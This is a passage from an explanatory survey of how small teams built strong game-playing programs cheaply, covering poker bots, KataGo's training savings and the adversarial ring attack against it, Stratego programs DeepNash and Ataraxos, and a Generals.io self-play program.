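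Kim and Sandholm showed, however, that someone who chooses AIVAT's estimates after seeing the hands can get almost any answer. Using the Pluribus data, they "proved" that every player had won, and also that every player had lost. They say that the original results were correct and that they know of no earlier study that made this mistake. But Sandholm is not a neutral judge of Pluribus, and outsiders can't repeat the full calculation because Pluribus's strategy is not public. Using only the published hands, Kim and Sandholm got estimates between −98 and −22 mbb, with standard errors of at least 75, which are too imprecise to confirm the win or cast much doubt on it.

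### Poker programs since 2019

Brown and Sandholm kept the code of Pluribus private because people could use it to cheat at online poker. Players can still study with commercial "solvers", which use similar methods to calculate near-equilibrium strategies. In July 2026, *GTO Wizard Launches Major Updates to its PLO Solver* (Pitt, 2026) reported that one solver now covered two-player pot-limit Omaha, in which each player gets four private cards, from the first bet to the last. The solver also lets users enter an opponent's habitual mistakes and calculate how to exploit them, which Pluribus never tried to do.

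Paterson and Sanders describe Patrick, a program designed solely to exploit opponents' mistakes. It ran on consumer hardware and played 64,267 hands online in early 2023, for stakes of one and two cents. It won about 30 mbb per hand after the site's fees, while the average player in those games lost 130. This shows that a two-person project can make a profitable poker program, but beating players at the lowest stakes is weak evidence of how it would do against professionals.

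Research on the underlying methods has continued. In 2020, Brown and colleagues published ReBeL, a more general framework for two-player games that combined self-play, search and neural networks. *SpinGPT* (2025) applied a language model to three-player poker, and *Real-Time Parallel Counterfactual Regret Minimization* (2026) addressed how to run the regret algorithm in parallel during play.

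## One developer makes an industrial method about fifty times cheaper: KataGo

Brown and Sandholm devised much of what made Pluribus cheap. David Wu, who works at the trading firm Jane Street, instead took a method that DeepMind had already published and looked for where it wasted computation. In June 2019 his Go program KataGo used about a fiftieth of the computation to reach the strength of ELF OpenGo, Facebook's reproduction of DeepMind's AlphaZero.

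Before KataGo, Wu wrote bot_Sharp, which won the Arimaa AI Challenge in 2015 by beating three top human players at Arimaa, a board game designed to be hard for computers. He faced much more competition in Go, where DeepMind and Facebook had already trained very strong programs and volunteers around the world were donating computer time to a third, Leela Zero. Wu wrote on Jane Street's blog that KataGo began as a personal project outside work. Jane Street supplied the computers for training it.

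### How AlphaZero learns

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19×19 grid, and each tries to control more of the board. A player captures a group of enemy stones by filling every empty point next to it.

AlphaZero's neural network has two outputs. The policy gives a probability for each possible move, and the value estimates the chance of winning. Before each move, the program runs a tree search that adds one position at a time to a tree of possible continuations. Go programmers call each addition a playout. To decide where to add the next position, the program walks down the tree, always taking the move with the highest score:

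Q + c × P × √N / (1 + n)

Q is the average value of the positions already reached through that move, and P is the policy's probability for it. The search has tried the move n times, out of N playouts for all the moves together. The constant c controls how much the program explores. Here is a made-up example with c = 1 after 100 playouts:

| Move | P | n | Q | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 80 | 0.52 | 0.52 + 0.60 × 10/81 = 0.594 |
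| B | 0.30 | 16 | 0.50 | 0.50 + 0.30 × 10/17 = 0.676 |
| C | 0.10 | 4 | 0.40 | 0.40 + 0.10 × 10/5 = 0.600 |

The next playout goes to B, which looks nearly as good as A and has had much less attention.

If the search stopped here, the three moves would have 80%, 16% and 4% of the playouts, compared with 60%, 30% and 10% in the original policy. The search therefore rates A higher than the network did. Training adjusts the policy toward the new percentages and, when the game ends, adjusts the value output toward the actual result. The improved network then guides the next searches, which find better moves for it to learn from. Like AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero uses no human games.

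The method takes a lot of computation because the network has to evaluate a position for almost every playout. ELF OpenGo used 1,600 playouts per move, so a 200-move game took around 320,000 evaluations. Each game still gives the value output only one win or loss to learn from.

### Where Wu found savings

The value output would learn faster from many quick games, but the policy needs long searches because a short one rarely improves on the network's first guess. Wu therefore varied the search length at random. KataGo ran a full search of 600 playouts on a quarter of the moves and a quick search of 100 on the rest, and it trained only on positions from the full searches. The average is 225 playouts per move, so the same computing produces about 2.7 times as many finished games as using full searches on every move. Wu later raised the two limits to 1,000 and 200.

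Wu also changed how the search explores. AlphaZero adds random noise to the policy so that the search sometimes tries unlikely moves. But if the first playout of such a move looks bad, the search tends to drop it, even when more playouts would have shown that it was good. KataGo gives each move that it tries in the current position at least √(2 × P × N) playouts, where P is the move's probability and N is the total number of playouts so far. After 400 playouts, a move with a probability of 2% gets at least 4. If the move is bad, these forced playouts would still teach the policy to choose it 1% of the time. KataGo therefore subtracts them from the training target, unless the ordinary formula would have chosen them anyway.

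Another saving came from the network's design. Networks for Go mostly combine each point with its neighbors, so information needs many layers to cross the board. Yet distant stones can matter immediately, as in a ko, where players could recapture the same point forever if the rules didn't make them move elsewhere before retaking it. The player with more urgent threats on the rest of the board usually wins the fight. In a few places, KataGo's network calculates averages and maximums over the whole board and feeds them back to every point, a technique called global pooling.

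The last big change gave the network more to learn from each game. KataGo also learns to predict who will own each of the 361 points at the end, the final score, and the opponent's next move. Suppose a player loses by three points because a group in one corner died. The ownership of that corner hints at where the game went wrong, which the result alone does not. Schraudolph, Dayan and Sejnowski had used ownership for the same purpose in 1993.

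Some of the additions were pure Go knowledge. Wu gave the network extra inputs that showed how many empty points were next to each group, which areas were permanently safe, and which stones the opponent could capture in a ladder, a zigzag chase that can run across the whole board. TD-Gammon had also benefited from hand-made inputs.

### What each saving contributed

Wu tested the changes by removing them one at a time and training each reduced version for about two days. The second-to-last column shows roughly how much longer training takes without each technique.

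| Technique removed | Elo points lost | Training time needed | Useful outside Go? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ownership and score targets | 190 | 1.65 times | The idea, where a result has parts to predict |
| Global pooling | 176 | 1.60 times | Yes |
| Go-specific inputs and passing rules | 161 | 1.55 times | No |
| Varied search effort | 87 | 1.37 times | Yes |
| Predicting the opponent's move | 74 | 1.30 times | Yes, in games with an opponent |
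| Forced exploration with pruned targets | 53 | 1.25 times | Yes |

Multiplying all six factors gives a speedup of about 9.1. Leaving out the Go-specific inputs reduces it to 5.9, and leaving out the ownership and score targets as well reduces it to 3.6. Most of the measured gain came from ideas that could help in other games, though these tests did not show that they would.

The product is well short of 50. Wu thought it was too low, because several of the techniques were still becoming more useful when the two-day runs stopped. He attributed some of the remaining difference to infrastructure and implementation. The test runs also kept other ways of saving computation that ELF lacked, such as starting with a small network, and these probably explain part of the difference.

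Wu could afford only a few test runs on his small budget, so he mostly guessed how much weight to give each extra training target. Better settings might have made KataGo even cheaper to train.

### Counting the factor of 50

KataGo's main run took 19 days and used at most 28 Nvidia V100s, which are graphics processors (GPUs) made for data centers. Most of them generated games, while up to four trained the network and tested new versions. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) gives the total as 513 GPU-days, or about 12,300 GPU-hours.

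ELF OpenGo used about two thousand GPUs for two weeks, or 28,000 GPU-days. AlphaZero used thousands of TPUs, Google's own AI chips, for several days. If a V100 GPU cost $3 an hour to rent, KataGo's run would have cost about $37,000 and ELF's about $2 million. KataGo was cheap for a Go program, but it still cost roughly 250 times as much as Pluribus.

Dividing ELF's GPU-days by KataGo's gives 55, which is close to the published factor. Wu calculated his figure differently, to avoid rewarding whoever had the better hardware or engineering. He counted how many times each program's network evaluated a position during self-play and multiplied by the approximate cost of one evaluation. For a network with b blocks (groups of layers) and c channels (the number of values it keeps for each point), he took that cost to be proportional to b × c². The formula shows how much KataGo saved by starting small:

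| Blocks and channels | Cost of one evaluation (final network = 1) | Day finished | Games so far | Approximate strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 and 96 | 0.04 | 0.75 | 0.4 million | Strong amateur |
| 10 and 128 | 0.13 | 1.75 | 1.0 million | Strong professional |
| 15 and 192 | 0.42 | 7.5 | 2.5 million | Superhuman |
| 20 and 256 | 1 | 19 | 4.2 million | Superhuman |

By Wu's estimates, KataGo reached strong professional level in less than two days on about 20 graphics processors.

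Wu rated the programs from about 21,000 games. He also ran three 400-game matches between KataGo and ELF on a single V100 GPU. KataGo won 239 games in the match where both programs used 1,600 playouts per move, and 246 and 254 in the two where the limit was mostly time. The first score corresponds to a lead of 69 ± 36 Elo points. KataGo was therefore at least as strong as ELF, so the comparison is fair in that respect.

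The computation is less certain because Wu had to estimate the number of ELF's evaluations from the length of its published games, a measure he called crude. But the two calculations agree well enough that KataGo was almost certainly tens of times cheaper.

The factor of about fifty compares only the final training runs. KataGo's ten shorter test runs took about 20 days in total, longer than the main run. If each used 20 graphics processors, they add about 400 GPU-days, and an earlier one-week run adds about 200 more. In that case, the project's computing cost at least twice as much as the final run alone, not counting Wu's own time. Facebook must have made trial runs too, so including them doesn't necessarily change the ratio between the projects.

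### Why the first figures were so different

Wu reported a much smaller gain at high levels of play when he first published his results in February 2019. On Jane Street's blog, he estimated that KataGo reached strong professional level up to five times as fast as Leela Zero, and learned almost 100 times as fast during some earlier parts of training.

Both figures came from the one-week run, which stopped too early for a proper comparison with ELF at full strength. Wu later reported on Jane Street's blog that the June run, with major bug fixes and slightly less hardware, overtook the earlier run in just over three days.

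The baseline also changed, from Leela Zero for the factor of 5 to ELF for the factor of 50. In the later results, KataGo was about 10 times as efficient as Leela Zero, so the estimate against Leela Zero only doubled.

The figure of almost 100 is the least informative of them, because bugs slowed the first 10 to 15% of Leela Zero's training and so exaggerated KataGo's early lead. Later, the comparison understated KataGo's advantage, because Leela Zero trained partly on games generated with ELF's networks and Wu did not count the computation used to produce them.

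KataGo shows that most of the hardware was unnecessary once the method was known. It doesn't refute the claim that fast progress requires a large team, because DeepMind's large team had already taken Go past the best humans and Wu was following a published result. KataGo also counts a little against Christiano's point about neglect, since Wu found a way to save a great deal of computation in a game that several well-equipped groups were working on. Perhaps saving computation was itself neglected, because a laboratory with thousands of processors had less need to do it.

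### From 28 processors to a volunteer project

After Wu's early runs, volunteers began donating computer time over the internet to generate KataGo's training games, as they had for Leela Zero. Wang and colleagues calculate that training KataGo's strongest network of 2022 had taken the equivalent of more than 15,000 V100 GPU-days, which is 29 times as much as the June 2019 run and more than half of ELF's total.

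The networks have changed too. KataGo's *Releases* announced a redesigned architecture, and the project's news page reports that a larger network, "b28", followed in May 2024. It took longer than its predecessor to evaluate each position but was expected to play better in the same total time. KataGo 1.16, released in April 2025, began recording extra data for experiments with the search. In the summer of 2026 the project released networks based on transformers, the design behind large language models. AI Sensei's *transformers are here better analysis for everyone* describes their analysis as significantly stronger at essentially the same speed, with fewer misread fights. AI Sensei sells KataGo analysis, so it has an interest in promoting the improvement, but it had already moved its servers to the new network.

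Wu remains the lead developer. Lantz says in *go lives*, an August 2026 interview with the Go teacher Nate Morse, that 52 people have contributed to the code. Today's KataGo is therefore evidence of what one developer can do with the help of a large community. The 2019 version is the better example of what is possible on a low budget.

### Opponents that win by playing badly

Wu already knew in 2019 that KataGo had weaknesses. He wrote on Jane Street's blog that otherwise superhuman Go programs were known to struggle with large fights and certain unusual shapes. He had no general fix, but he tried to train KataGo to handle one case, a famously difficult problem from a Japanese collection of 1713. After another week of training on 28 processors, with about 70% of the games starting from positions in the problem, KataGo could follow most of the known analysis. It also suggested three new moves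 that seemed to turn a narrow win for Black into a narrow win for White.

Wang and colleagues searched for such weaknesses by training a second program, an "adversary", on games against fixed copies of KataGo. The adversary could use KataGo's network to predict its opponent's replies. It started with random play and faced older versions of KataGo first, then newer ones that searched more.

Their first adversary took 20.4 GPU-days to train, 0.13% of the compute used to train KataGo, and won 99.9% of its games when KataGo played without search. A game of Go ends when both players pass, and human players then remove any stones that are obviously doomed. Under the computer rules KataGo used, those stones stay on the board and the territory around them doesn't count. The adversary won by getting KataGo to pass before capturing them. This flaw is fairly minor, since a standard version of the attack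 won only 15% of the time when KataGo searched just eight positions per move.

Wang and colleagues blocked the trick by stopping KataGo from passing while it could still affect the result. The change hardly weakened it in normal play. Then they trained a new adversary against the repaired program, and this adversary found a more serious weakness. The adversary lets KataGo build a large group of stones joined in a ring and then surrounds the group. KataGo doesn't detect the danger until the adversary can capture the whole group.

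| KataGo's search per move | Games won by the ring attack |
|---|---|
| None | 100% (1,048 of 1,048) |
| 4,096 positions | 95.7% (1,007 of 1,052) |
| 10 million positions | 72% |

KataGo is estimated to be already much stronger than the best humans when it searches 4,096 positions per move. More search helped, but KataGo still lost most of the games even with an enormous amount.

The adversary plays Go so badly that amateurs beat it easily, even though it beats KataGo, which beats professionals. Wang and colleagues report that human experts also used the ring attack, without a computer's help, to beat several superhuman programs consistently.

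Wu's savings in computation probably did not cause the weakness, because the same attack worked on other Go programs without further training. Another group had trained an adversary that won 65% of its games against a private reproduction of AlphaZero searching 800 positions per move. The more likely cause is self-play itself. A program that trains against itself learns to handle the mistakes and tricks it tends to produce, and it may almost never produce a ring like this one.

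Finding the ring attack, however, took nearly 14% as much computation as training KataGo, or about 2,200 GPU-days, which is four times what Wu used for the June 2019 run.

KataGo's developers added examples of the attack to its training, but Wang and colleagues found that the central weakness remained. In 2024 Tom Tseng and others from the same group tested three defenses: training on hand-made positions, training repeatedly against new adversaries, and switching to a transformer network. Some of these stopped known attacks, but newly trained adversaries beat all three, mostly with new versions of the ring. KataGo's move to transformers in 2026 therefore may not have fixed the problem.

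### The best human player with a head start

There is good, though indirect, evidence that KataGo was superhuman in ordinary play from 2019. It beat ELF OpenGo, which had won all 20 of its games against four of the world's top 30 players. A player only as strong as its opponents would have about a one-in-a-million chance of winning all 20.

In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, played KataGo in Seoul for a large prize. Shin placed two stones before KataGo's first move, a handicap that Morse told Lantz is worth about 18 points. Shin lost the first game, won the second by 4.5 points and won the third by 11.5.

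The conditions favored Shin in other ways too. The Chinese newspaper 羊城晚报 reported in *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026) that he had five hours per game, while KataGo had 20 seconds per move and could not calculate during his turns. Morse also thought the organizers had turned down some of the settings that make KataGo play more aggressively when it gives a handicap.

Shin did not use the ring attack. In the second game he chose a long opening sequence that he had memorized, which filled up a corner and left KataGo less room to catch up. He still gave back about 14 of his 18 points in that game and about 7 in the third. If he had lost the same number of points from an even start, he would have lost both games. (This is only a rough guide, because a player who is ahead will often give up points to stay safe.)

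The match was nevertheless closer than earlier results suggested. Morse said that FineArt, a Chinese program, wins about 90% of its casual games against professionals at the same handicap. If KataGo had a 90% chance of winning each game against Shin, Shin would have had less than a 3% chance of winning at least two of the three. Long thinking time and careful preparation evidently help the human player a lot. Two stones may be close to the gap in strength between Shin and KataGo under these conditions, although three games are too few to measure it well.

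KataGo is superhuman against people who play normal Go, but not against every opponent. An expert who knew the ring attack could beat the 2022 version, whereas Shin, playing ordinary Go four years later, needed a head start. Bowling and colleagues could calculate the most that any opponent would win against Cepheus. Nobody can do that for Go, which has around 10¹⁷² possible positions, so a long record of wins can't rule out a simple strategy that beats the program.

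## University groups beat top players at Stratego and Generals.io

David Wu made KataGo cheaply by improving a method that had already beaten the best Go players. No such method existed for Stratego, a board game in which players can't see which enemy piece is which, and DeepMind's program for it fell short of the top humans. In 2025, Ataraxos, a program by six researchers at four American universities, beat the most successful human player after a training run that cost less than $8,000. Zewe (2026) reports in *This game-playing AI is the new champ at Stratego* that *Nature* published the work in September 2026.

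Each Stratego player secretly arranges 40 pieces on the nearest four rows of a 10×10 board. The players then take turns moving one piece. When a piece moves onto an enemy piece, the players reveal both, and the higher rank captures the lower. A Bomb defeats any attacker except a Miner, and the Spy, the weakest piece, can capture the Marshal, the strongest, by attacking it. Capturing the enemy Flag wins the game.

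A set has eight Scouts, six Bombs, five Miners and smaller numbers of nine other types, so the number of ways to arrange one player's pieces is

40! / (8! × 6! × 5! × 4! × 4! × 4! × 3! × 2!) ≈ 1.4 × 10³³

DeepStack kept a separate number for each of the 1,326 hands a poker player can hold, which is impossible here. (Better search did help in another game with hidden pieces. Zhang and Sandholm (2026) used it in Obscuro, the first superhuman program for Fog of War chess, in which players see only part of the board.)

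### DeepNash, DeepMind's expert-level program

Before DeepMind's DeepNash, Stratego programs played like human amateurs. *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Perolat, de Vylder et al., 2022) describes how DeepNash learned through self-play, without human games or search. The paper has 34 authors, including Vincent de Boer, a three-time world champion who looked for weaknesses in successive versions.

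Ordinary self-play tends to cycle through the same strategies when information is hidden. In matching pennies, two players each choose heads or tails. The first wins if the choices match, and the second wins if they differ. If the first player favors heads, the second learns to play tails, so the first switches to tails, and so on. Poker programs avoid this by averaging their strategies from all rounds of training. That is hard with a large neural network, because the program would have to store every past version or train another network to imitate the average.

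DeepNash instead penalizes each player for departing from a reference strategy. If a player takes action a and the opponent takes action b, the player's adjusted reward is

r(a, b) − η log[π(a)/π_ref(a)] + η log[σ(b)/σ_ref(b)]

π(a) and σ(b) are how often the player and the opponent choose those actions, π_ref and σ_ref are the same frequencies in the reference strategies, and η sets the size of the penalty. Whatever one player loses through the penalty, the other gains, so the game stays zero-sum. Self-play on the adjusted game settles down instead of circling. The result is not yet an equilibrium of the real game, so DeepNash makes it the new reference and repeats the process.

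Perolat and colleagues illustrate this with matching pennies, using η = 0.2 and a reference in which both players almost always choose heads. They give the first two rows of the table, and the others follow from the same rule.

| Stage | Heads, player who wants a match | Heads, player who wants a difference |
|---|---|---|
| Starting reference | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| 1 | 90% | 26% |
| 2 | 47% | 39% |
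| 3 | 48% | 50% |

After three stages, both players are close to the equilibrium of 50%.

DeepNash won at least 97% of its games against each of eight earlier programs. In April 2022 it won 42 of 50 ranked games on the website Gravon and ranked third on both the yearly and all-time lists. DeepMind (2022) called Gravon the world's biggest online Stratego platform, but Sokota and colleagues, who built Ataraxos, report that most players had left it by then. Only 25 players appear in its final ranking for 2022. DeepNash's opponents also didn't know they were facing a program with a fixed strategy, so they had no reason to look for a weakness and exploit it repeatedly.

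A later test supports the makers of the rival program, who are not neutral judges. At the 2023 world championship, DeepNash won 19 demonstration games and lost nine, but most of the highest-ranked players who tried it beat it. Both results fit the claim by Perolat and colleagues, who had said only that DeepNash played like a human expert.

### How Ataraxos learns

Ataraxos uses three neural networks. The setup network arranges the 40 pieces, one square at a time. The move network chooses moves and estimates the chances of a win, loss or draw. The belief network predicts the opponent's hidden pieces. It is trained last, on games that the finished setup and move networks play against themselves.

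The setup network supplies the starting positions, and the results of the games train both it and the move network at the same time. Sokota and colleagues kept the two networks separate because arranging pieces and moving them are unrelated tasks, and the networks worked best with different designs and settings.

After each batch of games, the program estimates each move's advantage, which is how much better or worse the move turned out than the move network had predicted. Training makes moves with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. It also pulls the network toward random moves, which keeps its play varied.

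The strength of the pull and the learning rate, which controls the size of the training steps, both shrink from round to round. In round t, the strength of the pull is 0.05/t^0.3 and the learning rate is 0.5/t^1.1, kept between 0.000005 and 0.0001.

| Training round | Pull toward random moves | Learning rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.050 | 0.0001 |
| 2,000 | 0.005 | 0.0001 |
| 10,000 | 0.003 | 0.00002 |
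| 40,000 | 0.002 | 0.000005 |

A strong pull towards random play keeps self-play from going in circles even when the learning steps are large, so the network can improve quickly at first. But the pull also makes play worse, because good moves are not random. Training therefore has to weaken the pull over time and take smaller steps to stay stable. When Sokota and colleagues weakened it too slowly, the program didn't reach its full strength. When they weakened it too quickly, the program improved rapidly but then lost variety in its play, stopped learning and often became easy to exploit.

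Sokota had published the theory behind the method in 2023 with a group that included Noam Brown and Marc Lanctot, who was also one of DeepNash's authors.

### Searching with one more learning step

DeepNash played the moves its network suggested, after filtering out unlikely moves and obvious mistakes. Ataraxos first improves on them with a search:

1. The belief network generates possible arrangements of the opponent's hidden pieces, with likelier ones coming up more often.
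2. For each arrangement, the program tries every legal move and uses the move network to play both sides for another 39 moves. It does this about 1,000 times in total, so with 25 legal moves it would use 40 arrangements.
3. It averages the move network's estimates of the positions reached. This gives each legal move a value q between −1 (a certain loss) and 1 (a certain win).
4. It changes the probabilities of the moves once, much as a training step would, and picks a move at random using the new probabilities.

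The new probability of a move is proportional to

(e^q × ρ^0.002 × π^0.02)^(1/0.022)

π is the move network's probability, and ρ is the probability under random play. Suppose that two moves are equally likely under both, and that the search values them at 0.10 and 0.08. The ratio of their new probabilities is e^(0.02/0.022), or about 2.5, so the better move gets 71% and the other 29%. If the values differed by 0.10, the better move would get 99%.

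The program samples likely arrangements, so it never has to list all 10³³. A human may play very differently from Ataraxos, which would make both the guesses and the simulated moves misleading. The factor π^0.02 limits the effect of these errors by keeping the search's move choices close to the move network's.

Sokota and colleagues found that Ataraxos with the full search rated about 120 Elo points higher than the move network alone. Without the π factor, it rated about 360 points below the move network, because it had learned to exploit habits that other opponents don't share. Replacing the belief network with guesses that ignored the opponent's strategy lowered its rating by about 70 points, though the margin of error was large.

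### The match against Pim Niemeijer

Pim Niemeijer of the Netherlands has won four world championships and 15 national ones, and was ranked first for more than 600 weeks. Another championship veteran called him "the best Stratego player ever." Niemeijer had beaten DeepNash at the 2023 demonstration.

Niemeijer played 20 games against Ataraxos over three weeks. He received $1,000 for taking part, plus $100 for each win and $50 for each draw. He knew the program would not adapt to him, so he could test a weakness in one game and use it again in the next. De Boer considered this a large handicap for Ataraxos.

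Ataraxos won 15 games, lost one and drew four, scoring 85% with draws counted as half a win. If the two players were equally strong, Ataraxos would win at least 15 of 16 decisive games only about once in 3,900 matches. That calculation assumes the games were independent, but they weren't, because Niemeijer kept changing his approach. Sokota and colleagues give the figure with the same warning. Still, the result is so lopsided that a more careful calculation would probably favor Ataraxos too.

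Each player started with 15 minutes and got three free seconds per move, the standard setting on the website where they played. Ataraxos needed about 1.3 seconds per move. A slower match might have been closer, since long thinking time seems to have helped Shin Jin-seo against KataGo.

Ataraxos also played anyone who wanted a game at the world championship in August 2025, winning 38 games and losing two. These opponents varied in strength, so the score is weaker evidence of how Ataraxos compares with top players. Still, the result makes it unlikely that Niemeijer lost only because he played badly for a few weeks or had a style that suited the program.

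Players noticed that Ataraxos puts valuable pieces near the front more often than people do, and that its moves reveal less about which piece is which. It keeps stalling when it is losing, which some people consider rude. AtaraxosAI's *Ataraxos vs. Pim Niemeijer* shows all 20 games.

Ataraxos is superhuman by the usual standard of match results, but twenty games can't rule out a hidden flaw like KataGo's weakness to the ring attack.

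### What the training cost

Sokota and colleagues trained the setup and move networks for a week on 16 H100s, Nvidia graphics processors for data centers, and the belief network for four days on four of them, a total of 3,072 GPU-hours. They put the cost at under $8,000 at the 2025 prices of Voltage Park, a company that rents out processors, which works out to at most $2.60 per GPU-hour.

| | DeepNash | Ataraxos |
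|---|---|---|
| Authors | 34 | 6 |
| Hardware | 1,024 TPU nodes for two to three months | 16 H100s for a week, then 4 for four days |
| Cost at 2025 rental prices | $3 million to $4.5 million | under $8,000 |
| Games of self-play | 5.5 billion | 163 million |
| Training examples | 5 to 10 trillion | about 50 billion |

Sokota and colleagues estimate that Ataraxos used about 1/500 of DeepNash's computing cost, 1/30 of its games and 1/100 of its training examples. DeepNash's cost is approximate because one of its authors recalled the training time from memory. The estimates leave out salaries and earlier experiments. New York University provided the computers, and federal grants supported much of the research.

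Ataraxos cost less to train than DeepNash partly because it learned more from each game and partly because each game was cheaper. It needed about 34 times fewer games, which its fast simulator can't explain, because speed doesn't change how much the program learns from a game. If the total saving was a factor of 500, each game was also about 15 times cheaper. The simulator and the program's small networks both helped lower the cost per game. Newer hardware probably did too, since an H100 does more work per dollar than the TPUs that DeepNash used.

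Ataraxos trained on at most a quarter of the moves in each batch, those with the largest advantages, positive or negative. In many positions the choice of move hardly matters, so the network has little to learn from them. This filter made each round of training about 2.5 times as fast, and the program also learned more from the same number of games.

Sokota and colleagues tested other parts of the method by removing them. Play got clearly worse when they stopped shrinking the learning rate or the pull toward random moves. It also got worse when they replaced the learned setups with random ones, partly because the move network then relied on bad assumptions about where enemy pieces were. They did not adjust the remaining settings after each removal, so each part may matter less than the tests suggest.

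Sokota and colleagues proposed a match between Ataraxos and DeepNash, but DeepMind replied that DeepNash's code no longer worked, so a direct match can't show how much stronger Ataraxos is. Results against five older programs that both faced don't show the difference either. DeepNash won 98% to 100% of those games and Ataraxos 97% to 99%, even though only Ataraxos could beat Niemeijer.

A small team surpassed the best human Stratego players after a large team at DeepMind had fallen short. This is strong evidence that fast progress doesn't require a large team, and some evidence that a large team isn't always enough. DeepMind did take Stratego programs from amateur to expert level, though, and might have gone further if it had kept working on the game. It had also shown that regularized self-play could work at this scale, which probably made the approach less risky for the small team.

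### Barrage Stratego, Hanabi and dou dizhu

Sokota and colleagues used the same techniques in three other games, each with its own training run.

| Game | Training, in GPU-hours | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barrage Stratego | 1,200 (H100) | Three of the four top-ranked humans | Won all four series of 50 games |
| Hanabi | 72 (L40) for each number of players | Best earlier programs | Highest average score for two, three, four and five players |
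| Dou dizhu | 224 (H100) | PerfectDou and DouZero | Beat both |

Barrage is a faster version of Stratego with eight pieces per side. The belief network was not ready when the test began, so the program played its first three series without search. It easily beat the players ranked third and fourth, but against Niemeijer, ranked first, it had only 26 wins, 21 losses and three draws. If the two were equally strong, the program would do at least that well more than a quarter of the time. Its second series against him, played with search, is better evidence that it was superhuman. It won 31 games, lost 14 and drew five, even though he had already had 50 games to study its setups.

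In Hanabi, everyone cooperates to play cards in the right order, and players can see every hand except their own. A perfect score is 25. With five players, Ataraxos got a perfect score in 27% of games without search and in 58% when all five copies searched. Dou dizhu is a Chinese card game in which two players team up against a third. In both games, Ataraxos was compared with other programs, so the results don't show that it is better than the best humans.

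### Self-play in Generals.io

*Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026) uses several ideas from Ataraxos in a program that plays Generals.io, an online strategy game with several thousand active players. Lisý and Schmid had both worked on DeepStack.

In Generals.io, two players each start with one base, called a general, on a grid of up to 23×23 squares. They gather armies, take territory and try to capture each other's general. Both move at the same time, once every half second. A player sees only the squares next to their own territory, but a public scoreboard shows the size of each side's territory and army.

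Straka and Schmid's earlier program, zero v3, needed a lot of human help. It first imitated replays of expert games, then practiced against a small group of its own versions, with rewards during the game as well as at the end. It reached the top 25 on the public ranking.

The new program started from random play and learned only from wins and losses, always playing against the current version of itself. This method is much simpler than the ones used to train the leading programs for StarCraft II and Dota 2, which also played against past versions of themselves.

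An untrained program moves at random and almost never finds the enemy, because the generals are normally at least 17 steps apart. Training therefore began with the generals two to six steps apart. Whenever the program won at least 60% of 512 games against an opponent that moved at random, the distance increased, to 4 to 8 steps, then 6 to 13, 11 to 17 and 17 to 28.

The final run took seven days on four H200s, a newer version of the H100. That is 672 GPU-hours, or about $1,750 at the H100 price of $2.60 an hour, though H200s usually cost more to rent. The other training runs that Straka and colleagues list together used about 2,900 GPU-hours, more than four times as many.

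The program trained only on the quarter of moves with the largest advantages, as Ataraxos had. In Generals.io, this didn't clearly help it learn more from each game, but it roughly doubled the number of training rounds completed in a day. Playing with a running average of the network's weights over about the last thousand rounds also helped and took little compute. From round 4,000 onward, this average was 65 Elo points stronger than the latest network.

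Human guidance still saved training time. In a separate test, networks that received extra rewards for land and army size were 150 Elo points ahead of networks without them after 24 hours of training on one processor. After 48 hours, the lead had shrunk to about 90. Straka and colleagues suspect that it would keep shrinking with more training, and their final program learned from about ten times as many turns of play as the networks in this test. In this game, more computing could apparently make up for the lack of human guidance, and a university group could afford the computing it took.

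### How strong the Generals.io program is

The program competed in the public rankings for two months from April 2026, using two accounts. It ranked first in all ten weekly tables and won 946 of 1,147 rated games. It won 110 of 158 games against people rated at least 100, roughly the top level on the site.

| Opponent | Wins | Losses | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mithraaaa | 189 | 67 | 74% |
| shimatetsu | 32 | 18 | 64% |
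| Human.exe, the best hand-written program | 13 | 0 | 100% |
| zero v3 | 22 | 1 | 96% |

Generals.io players consider Mithraaaa the best of all time, and chance can't plausibly explain the program's 189–67 record against Mithraaaa. The program used the same fixed strategy in every game, so Mithraaaa had far more opportunity to find a weakness than Niemeijer had in Stratego.

The result against shimatetsu is less certain. The program led 25–17 when the two-month test ended, and it would do at least that well against an equal opponent about one time in seven. Straka and colleagues kept counting until September, and the program won seven of the eight later games to lead 32–18. It would do at least that well against an equal opponent about 3% of the time.

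They also recalculated everyone's rating from 173,776 games. The program came first under all six methods, but with varying confidence. Under one version that gave extra weight to recent games, there was a 25% chance that some other player was at least as strong. The two long series are better evidence, and together they make a good case that the program is superhuman.

Part of the program's advantage may be speed. It chose each move in about 0.03 seconds on an ordinary laptop, while a person has to read the board and act within half a second. The matches can't show how well it would do in a slower version of the game.

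### How much a fast simulator saves

Both groups wrote simulators that run entirely on graphics processors, so the game and the network don't have to keep exchanging data with a slower ordinary processor. Straka and colleagues compared their new simulator with their earlier one.

| Simulator | Turns per second | Time to simulate the final run |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier version, 64-thread server | 8,800 | 52 days |
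| New version, same server | 684,000 | 16 hours |
| New version, one H200 | 42.8 million | 16 minutes |

The last column divides the roughly 40 billion turns in the final run by each speed. With the earlier simulator, playing those turns on one server would have taken seven times as long as the whole seven-day training run. With the new one, it took almost no time. Nearly all of the seven days went into running and training the network, so an even faster simulator would have saved very little.

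Sokota and colleagues designed the simulator for Ataraxos to run about ten million moves per second. At that speed, the 208 billion moves in the training run would take less than six hours. To save memory, the simulator reconstructed past positions when the training program needed them instead of storing them all. Its speed also helped before the final run, because a group on a small budget could try more settings.

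A simulator like this has to follow the rules exactly. Straka and colleagues checked theirs by replaying 10,000 games from the website, and every square matched the official version after every turn. Zewe suggests business negotiations and military maneuvers as future uses for Ataraxos. Nobody can check a simulated negotiation this way, so a program could play millions of them and learn strategies that fail with real people.

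## Mathematics: small searches whose results can be checked exactly

Some mathematical problems suit small teams even better than games do. A search for a counterexample needs no opponent, a program can score each attempt immediately, and a single counterexample, which anyone can check, is enough to disprove a conjecture. A failed search doesn't prove that no counterexample exists, though, because the next attempt might have found one.

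### Wagner's counterexamples

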